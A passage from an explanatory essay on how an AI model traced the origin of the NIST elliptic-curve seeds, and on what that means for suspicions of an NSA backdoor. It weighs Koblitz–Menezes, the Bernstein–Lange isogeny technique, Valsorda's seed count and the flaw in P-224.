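Cook, who put the result down largely to brute force, thinks the discovery does not imply that language models threaten encryption. He distinguishes it from "speculation" that AI laboratories are looking for weaknesses in cryptographic methods. He is right that tracing a public number is different from breaking a cipher. But by October it was no longer speculation that laboratories were looking for such weaknesses, because Anthropic had published the HAWK and AES attacks almost three months earlier.

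TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), a summary of a discussion by the security commentator Steve Gibson, takes the opposite view, that Claude approached the problem much like a human cryptanalyst but at computer speed. The page, which is labelled "AI-generated, human-reviewed", then describes a method closer to what Cook had in mind, in which Claude started generators from one timestamp after another until the output matched. In Owen's account, Claude found the dates at the end, after recovering the states with LLL. Owen's account is the better guide because it follows Anthropic's report much more closely.

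A third opinion comes from a pseudonymous blogger, claudenews (2026), in *The weird part isn't the crypto*, who was most impressed that Claude "changed hypotheses" instead of repeating the rumour about a hashed phrase. The blogger adds "if that's accurate", and this caution is justified because Claude never took up a false lead and the employee hadn't given it one. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that Claude started with a different hypothesis.

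Suspecting the C library still looks like the main achievement, because the methods Claude used afterwards were old. Many cryptographers could have applied them in a day or two if somebody had given them that idea.

The 25 years that the question stayed open are weak evidence of how hard it was to suspect the C library, because for most of that time hardly anyone was looking. The organised search lasted three years, and its participants expected to find an English sentence. When Weis discussed his inquiry in 2023, the episode notes of Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) referred to the day when "we find an intelligible English string". The delay is better evidence of how firmly people believed Solinas than of how difficult the problem was. Claude made a good guess quickly, but few people are known to have tried to make it and failed.

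Giving the same question to other models would help show how unusual the guess was. Nobody appears to have published an attempt with a publicly available model. A fair test would need a model with no internet access whose training ended before 16 October 2026, because otherwise the answer could be in its training data or it could look the answer up. The test would also need Anthropic's prompt.

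## Does the result rule out a weakness chosen by the NSA?

The result does not strictly rule out a deliberately chosen weakness. Someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried different clock readings until the generator gave a weak curve, and the published seeds would look the same. But this method offers only about a billion usable curves, so the weakness would have to affect roughly one in a billion of the curves that everyone else considers safe, and outsiders would have to have missed it since 1997. Before October 2026, a suspicious person could suppose that the weakness was far rarer, because nobody knew of any limit on how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from.

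### How many weak curves there would have to be

Because the seeds are hashed, a saboteur can't choose a particular curve and has to try seeds until one produces a weak curve. Koblitz and Menezes based their 2015 argument on this. A rarer weakness takes more seeds to find, so limiting the number of seeds also limits how rare the weakness can be.

Koblitz and Menezes worked through an example for a 256-bit prime. Of the roughly 2²⁵⁷ different curves, about one in 2⁸ has prime order, which leaves some 2²⁴⁹ that everyone regards as safe. If the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, or about one in a trillion, it would expect to find a weak curve after trying 2⁴⁸ seeds. But there would then be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves, and Koblitz and Menezes think it highly unlikely that academic researchers would have overlooked such a large family. When they last revised the paper, in 2018, nobody had found a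 new class of weak curves over prime fields since 1997.

The large number of weak curves is a little misleading. A researcher examining random curves would almost certainly never find a weakness that affects one in a trillion, however many such curves exist. The argument also has to assume that so large a family would share some property that mathematicians would notice for other reasons. That seems likely, but nobody can calculate how likely.

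Bernstein and colleagues were less willing to assume that weaknesses are rare. They estimated that publicly known attacks would work on anywhere from one in 16 to about one in 2²⁵ unscreened curves, depending on the attack. They concluded that the share of curves vulnerable to a secret attack might fall anywhere in a similar range. One standard attack succeeds in around 2⁵⁰ steps on curves whose order has no prime factor above 2¹⁰⁰, and about 12 per cent of 256-bit curves meet that condition.

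All those common weaknesses come from small factors in the number of points, either on the curve or on its twist, a companion curve with the same prime, so anyone who counts the points can see them. The two classes that surprised the experts, in 1990 and 1997, are extremely rare. At the size of P-224, the 1997 class includes fewer than one curve in 2¹⁰⁰. So far, no known weakness has been both common and surprising, which supports Koblitz and Menezes, although two surprises are a small sample.

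Koblitz and Menezes also gave historical reasons. The curves came from the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, and the pair knew of no evidence that its leaders in the 1990s had weakened a standard. Most of the misconduct that Snowden exposed took place after 2001. These reasons are weaker. Koblitz and Menezes warned that their article was not an academic paper and that some of its facts had no named source. Both also had a personal interest in the subject, since Koblitz had helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography and Menezes, by Weis's account, had chaired the committee that accepted the curves. Even so, they advised using other curves, partly because those were faster and partly to keep everybody happy.

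### The Bernstein–Lange technique

In September 2017 Bernstein told Koblitz and Menezes, who described it in the 2018 version of their paper, about a method he and Tanja Lange had worked out that needs far fewer weak curves. It requires the NSA to have known of only 2⁶¹ weak curves with prime order, or one usable curve in 2¹⁸⁸, which is too rare to find by trying seeds in the ordinary way.

The method relies on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve the addition of points. Someone who knows an isogeny from curve A to curve B can carry a discrete logarithm problem from A to B and solve it there. Two curves over the same prime have an isogeny between them exactly when they have the same order. A saboteur could therefore publish a curve that isn't weak in itself, as long as it has the same order as a weak curve and the saboteur knows an isogeny from it to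 the weak one.

Matching orders is much easier than hitting a weak curve. By Hasse's theorem, a curve over a 256-bit prime has one of about 2¹³⁰ possible orders, and roughly 2¹²² of those are prime. If the saboteur has 2⁶¹ weak curves and 2⁶¹ curves made from seeds, all with prime order, they form 2¹²² pairs. Each pair has about one chance in 2¹²² of matching, so the saboteur can expect about one match.

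The saboteur would proceed as follows:

1. Produce a long sequence of curves from hash outputs. Half the time, turn the output into a curve's coefficient, as the standard does. The other half, use it to pick a curve from the secret weak class.
2. Search the sequence for a seeded curve and a weak curve with the same prime order. Because only about one order in 2⁸ is prime, this takes around 2⁷⁰ curves.
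3. Starting from each of the two curves, take random steps along simple isogenies until both walks arrive at the same curve. The two walks together give the route.
4. Publish the seed.

About 2¹²⁷ curves share each order on average, so the walks in step 3 should meet after roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. Bernstein and Lange also suggested ways to reduce the computation in step 2. The saboteur could first calculate only each order's remainder after division by a fixed number, and finish the count only when two remainders matched.

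Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the technical difficulty of making a weak curve. They still doubted that the NSA knew of even 2⁶¹ weak curves that remain unknown to academics. They also calculated that the search would need at least 2⁸⁶ operations on single bits, which they thought was almost certainly beyond the agency in 1997. This lower bound assumes a fast search, with only about 65,000 bit operations per curve. When Bernstein's team looked for a 256-bit curve in 2015, each candidate took about four seconds on one processor core.

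But the technique had greatly weakened the argument based on the size of the class. It is hard to believe that everyone overlooked a family of 2²⁰⁹ curves, but much easier to believe that they overlooked one of 2⁶¹. The case against a backdoor in P-256 now relied heavily on how much computing the NSA could do in 1997, which outsiders can only estimate.

### Thirty bits of freedom

The clock readings changed this, because the Bernstein–Lange technique requires searching about 2⁷⁰ seeds, far more than the NSA's recipe can produce. Valsorda counted the possible seeds using two assumptions that favour the saboteur. The first is that the NSA could have used any second in 1997 or 1998 as its starting value, whatever the real time was, which gives 63 million choices, or about 2²⁶. The second is that it could have published any of the first 16 usable candidates in each run, which multiplies the choices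 by 2⁴. The total is just over a billion, or "barely 30 bits of freedom", where each bit doubles the number of choices.

With a billion curves to choose from, the NSA could expect to find a weak one only if at least one usable curve in a billion was weak. For P-256, that means about 2²¹⁹ weak curves, a thousand times as many as in the example that Koblitz and Menezes found implausible. The table shows how the figure changes if the NSA had more freedom than Valsorda assumed.

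| What the NSA could choose | Usable P-256 curves to choose from | Weak P-256 curves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any seed, with 2⁴⁸ tries (Koblitz and Menezes) | 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁰⁹ |
| Any second of 1997–98, first 16 usable candidates (Valsorda) | 2³⁰ | 2²¹⁹ |
| Any 32-bit starting value, first 16 usable candidates | 2³⁶ | 2²¹³ |
| Any internal state of the generator | 2³⁹ | 2²¹⁰ |

The last two rows cover the possibility that somebody set the clock to a false date or typed in a starting value by hand. The last row does not depend on the clock. The generator can produce at most 2⁴⁸ seeds, and about one in 600 gives a usable P-256 curve, so even a saboteur with complete control of the generator's state would have had slightly less choice than in the 2015 example.

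Valsorda says that the finding "completely" rules out the Bernstein–Lange technique. That is very nearly true of the technique as Bernstein and Lange described it, because with 2³⁰ seeded curves and 2⁶¹ weak ones, the chance of a matching order is about one in two billion.

He also says that 30 bits are too few for any "NOBUS" ("nobody but us") backdoor, a weakness that only its maker can exploit, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Such a backdoor depends on a secret that nobody else can guess, and an opponent can quickly try the roughly one billion possible values of 30 bits.

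A larger weak class would make the isogeny method possible again. To expect a match with only 2³⁰ seeded curves, the NSA would need weak curves with about 2⁹² different prime orders. That is far fewer than 2²¹⁹, so the clock readings don't fully restore the original argument about the size of the class. Nobody can work through 2⁹² curves one by one, so in addition to the secret attack, the agency would have needed a quick way to tell whether any weak curve had a given order and a way to construct that curve.

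Using even 30 bits would have taken a lot of computation. For P-256, finding 16 usable candidates for every second of two years means counting the points on about 300 billion curves. At the speed of the Bernstein team's 2015 search, that would take one processor core 40,000 years. The team describes a shortcut that makes the work about ten times faster, but computers in 1997 were much slower. The NSA could have avoided most of the counting only if it could recognise the weakness from the coefficient b alone, since it could then have counted points on just the few weak curves.

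### The skipped candidates

The runs contain 11 usable candidates that never appeared in a standard and only 10 that did. If anyone at the NSA chose among the candidates, it would show in the differences between these two groups.

The rule that rejects curves whose order has more bits than the prime is mechanical. Anyone can apply it to every candidate and get the same result, so it is not a sign that the NSA hand-picked curves. It also never affects P-256.

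The result leaves very little room for choosing a seed. The published seed is the first usable candidate in its run for P-192, P-384 and P-521, the second for P-256, and the fourth for P-224. According to Owen, Anthropic does not know why the program skipped the earlier candidates, but considers it implausible that anyone used the skips to select weakened curves, because there were so few.

If the NSA had passed over sound curves and kept weak ones, ten of the 21 usable curves in the log would be weak, so nearly half of all usable curves would have to share the weakness. Anyone who generated a usable curve at random would have about an even chance of getting a weak one, and the NSA could have sabotaged the standard almost as well by picking curves at random.

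The pattern of skips also looks accidental. The program skipped no usable candidates before four of the ten published seeds, one before three of them, two before one, and three before the other two. If a coin toss had decided whether to skip each usable candidate, the expected numbers of seeds would be about 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.25 (the last for three or more skips). P-256 and P-384, which the NSA later approved for secret material, together account for only one of the 11 skips, although a saboteur would presumably have taken the most trouble over them.

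One of Valsorda's two guesses about the cause is that the tests on each curve drew numbers from the same generator, so the program never tried some of the candidates in his log. He notes that one might then expect regular gaps, but the gaps are irregular. Another difficulty is that all ten published seeds start at an exact multiple of 20 bytes from the beginning of their run, so the tests would have had to use up numbers in multiples of 20 bytes every time.

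His other guess is a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time. This is believable, because counting points was at the limit of what software could do in 1997. Such a bug would also have done no lasting harm because, as Koblitz and Menezes point out, anyone given a curve and its supposed order can quickly confirm the order with certainty. People would have discovered a bug that accepted bad curves, and one that rejected good curves would not show in the standard.

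Another possibility is that the NSA was screening out a weakness. It did something similar in 1995, when it made a small, unexplained change to the original SHA hash function. About ten years later, outside researchers found attacks that worked on the old version but not on the new one, SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes think the agency had probably found the attack first. But no familiar safety test for curves rejects about half of those with prime order. In the Bernstein team's sample, practically every curve passed one such test, about 99 per cent passed another, and fewer than one in 100 of the curves with prime order also had a twist with prime order. A protective rule would therefore have to address a weakness that outsiders still don't know about, which makes a bug the simpler explanation.

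The Bernstein team's paper describes another case of such a mismatch. When the team wrote a program that followed the German Brainpool standard exactly, it reproduced Brainpool's curves only at the largest size. The procedure that does produce the other curves treats a failed coefficient slightly differently, and it appeared in print only some years later. The team found no sign that anyone had mentioned the discrepancy. Brainpool had set out to be transparent, so a gap between a written procedure and the software behind it is poor evidence of bad intent.

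### Could the NSA have chosen the recipe?

Valsorda's count is based on a fixed recipe. But somebody chose to use lrand48, keep one byte from each call, and continue the run after a failure. A different recipe would have given different seeds. If the NSA had tried many recipes as well as many clock readings, it would have had more than 30 bits of freedom.

Bernstein and colleagues showed how much freedom of this kind a respectable procedure can hide. They listed 17 mathematical constants that the public would probably accept as innocent, then combined these and their reciprocals with different hash functions, counters and ways of arranging the input. Each choice looks natural by itself. They found that plausible variations on Brainpool's procedure could generate millions of curves, enough to target a weakness that affects one curve in a million. Variations on a Microsoft procedure meant to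 leave even less room for choice gave hundreds of thousands.

The NSA could also have varied the recipe by using the C library's rand or random, keeping the bytes in reverse order, or reading the clock again after each failure. A generous estimate of a million plausible recipes would add 20 bits, for a total of 50. The NSA could then have targeted a weakness that affects one usable curve in 10¹⁵. The Bernstein–Lange technique, with 2⁶¹ weak curves, would have had about one chance in 2,000 of working. On that assumption, "completely" is a little too strong, though the odds would still be very poor.

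The extra 20 bits are probably unwarranted. All six prime-curve runs used the same recipe, and the earliest took place three months before the run for P-256. Once the recipe was fixed, only the clock reading could vary. The NSA could have tried recipes for all the curves together, but it would have needed one recipe that worked for every curve it wanted to weaken.

The Brainpool comparison also fails because the NSA never published how it chose the seeds. A saboteur who manipulates a respectable-looking procedure does so to publish it and win people's trust. The ANSI procedure required only an arbitrary string, so the NSA could have tried as many strings as its computers could handle, from any source, and submitted whichever it liked. Limiting itself to the output of lrand48 would have made sabotage harder and gained it nothing in 1997. The limit could have helped only if the NSA expected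 somebody to trace the seeds one day, and in that case it is strange that Solinas told Bernstein about a hashed joke instead of the generator.

A clock reading is better evidence of innocence than the joke that Schneier publicised in 2023 would have been, because two years contain only about 63 million seconds, whereas nobody could have counted the jokes available to the NSA.

### P-224's known flaw

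One of the five curves, P-224, does have a recognised defect, which involves its twist. An attacker can exploit it when a programmer uses P-224 to agree on encryption keys, multiplies points by a particular published method, reuses a key for more than a few sessions, and leaves out a check on incoming data. The attacker can then send points that lie on the twist instead of the curve. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that recovering the key takes about 2⁵⁸ point additions, which a well-funded organisation could carry out. They suggest that a saboteur might deliberately pick a curve that makes such mistakes dangerous.

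Their own figures suggest that P-224's weakness was bad luck instead. They estimate that about 15 per cent of curves over the P-224 prime are open to a twist attack of 2⁶⁰ operations or fewer, which makes them about as weak as P-224, so nobody would have needed to search for such a curve. The attack also fails if the programmer includes a check that each received point lies on the curve.

### Verdicts on the curves

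Owen reports that Anthropic considers a deliberate backdoor "much less plausible" after the discovery. That wording fits the evidence well. The Anthropic researchers showed how the seeds were made, which leaves very little room for a backdoor. Cook slightly overstates this by writing that they showed the curves had no backdoor in their seeds. Robinson, whose organisation issues certificates that rely on this kind of cryptography, calls the answer reassuring.

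Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, Bernstein's competing design, partly because the discovery about the seeds removed a remaining objection. He already liked the NIST curves. In his 2023 bounty announcement, he considered the fears about the seeds unfounded and thought the curves were "looking better and better". Most of his reasons concern mistakes that programmers make. The older formulas for adding points had special cases that were easy to get wrong, but in 2015 Joost Renes, Craig Costello and Lejla Batina published efficient formulas that work for every pair of points. Newer ways of signing no longer depend entirely on a good random number for each signature. Programmers can also use arithmetic code that comes with a computer-checked proof. Because the NIST prime curves have prime order, they avoid a group of attacks that designers using Curve25519 have to guard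 against.

Neither Bernstein nor Lange appears to have responded publicly to the discovery. Their criticism never depended on the seeds alone. In *Failures in NISTs ECC standards*, which they had first sent to NIST as comments the previous month, Bernstein and Lange (2016) noted that the curves in NIST's signature standard are also used in other protocols, particularly for key agreement. The twist attack on P-224 arises in key agreement. The origin of the NIST seeds does not affect the case for preferring Curve25519 because it is harder to misuse.

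Cook also says suspicion held back adoption of the curves. Two years after the Snowden revelations, Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic-curve cryptography, although interest in designing new curves grew. Both could be right, since some developers may have chosen Curve25519 for new software while older systems kept P-256.

### Why users need not act

Anthropic says that "there is no action to be taken" and that most researchers already trusted the curves. The discovery changes none of the numbers in the standard. The seeds have been public since 1999, and knowing which generator produced them doesn't help anyone compute a private key. Software that uses P-256 doesn't need new keys or certificates as a result, and people who chose another curve out of suspicion don't need to switch back. The base points that remain unexplained don't affect security, and B-163,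 the only curve whose seed is still unexplained, is too small for new systems.

An attack that works against every elliptic curve would not depend on which seeds NIST published, so the origin of the seeds cannot rule one out. Koblitz and Menezes considered this possibility after the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended list in 2015 but kept P-384. A general attack that took about the cube root of n steps, instead of the square root, would explain the choice. It would reduce the work for P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, while P-384 would still require 2¹²⁸. Bernstein and Lange had published a method with that running time in 2013, but it needs about 2¹⁷¹ steps of preparation for a curve the size of P-256, so it is useless in practice. Koblitz and Menezes found it hard to believe that the NSA had an efficient general attack that nobody outside the agency had thought of.

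In December 2026 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which makes this question more pressing. Valsorda took the call as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves in general are likely broken or weakened. If the cause turns out to be new mathematics rather than a quantum computer, there will also be less reason to assume that outside researchers would have found any serious weakness in elliptic curves by now.
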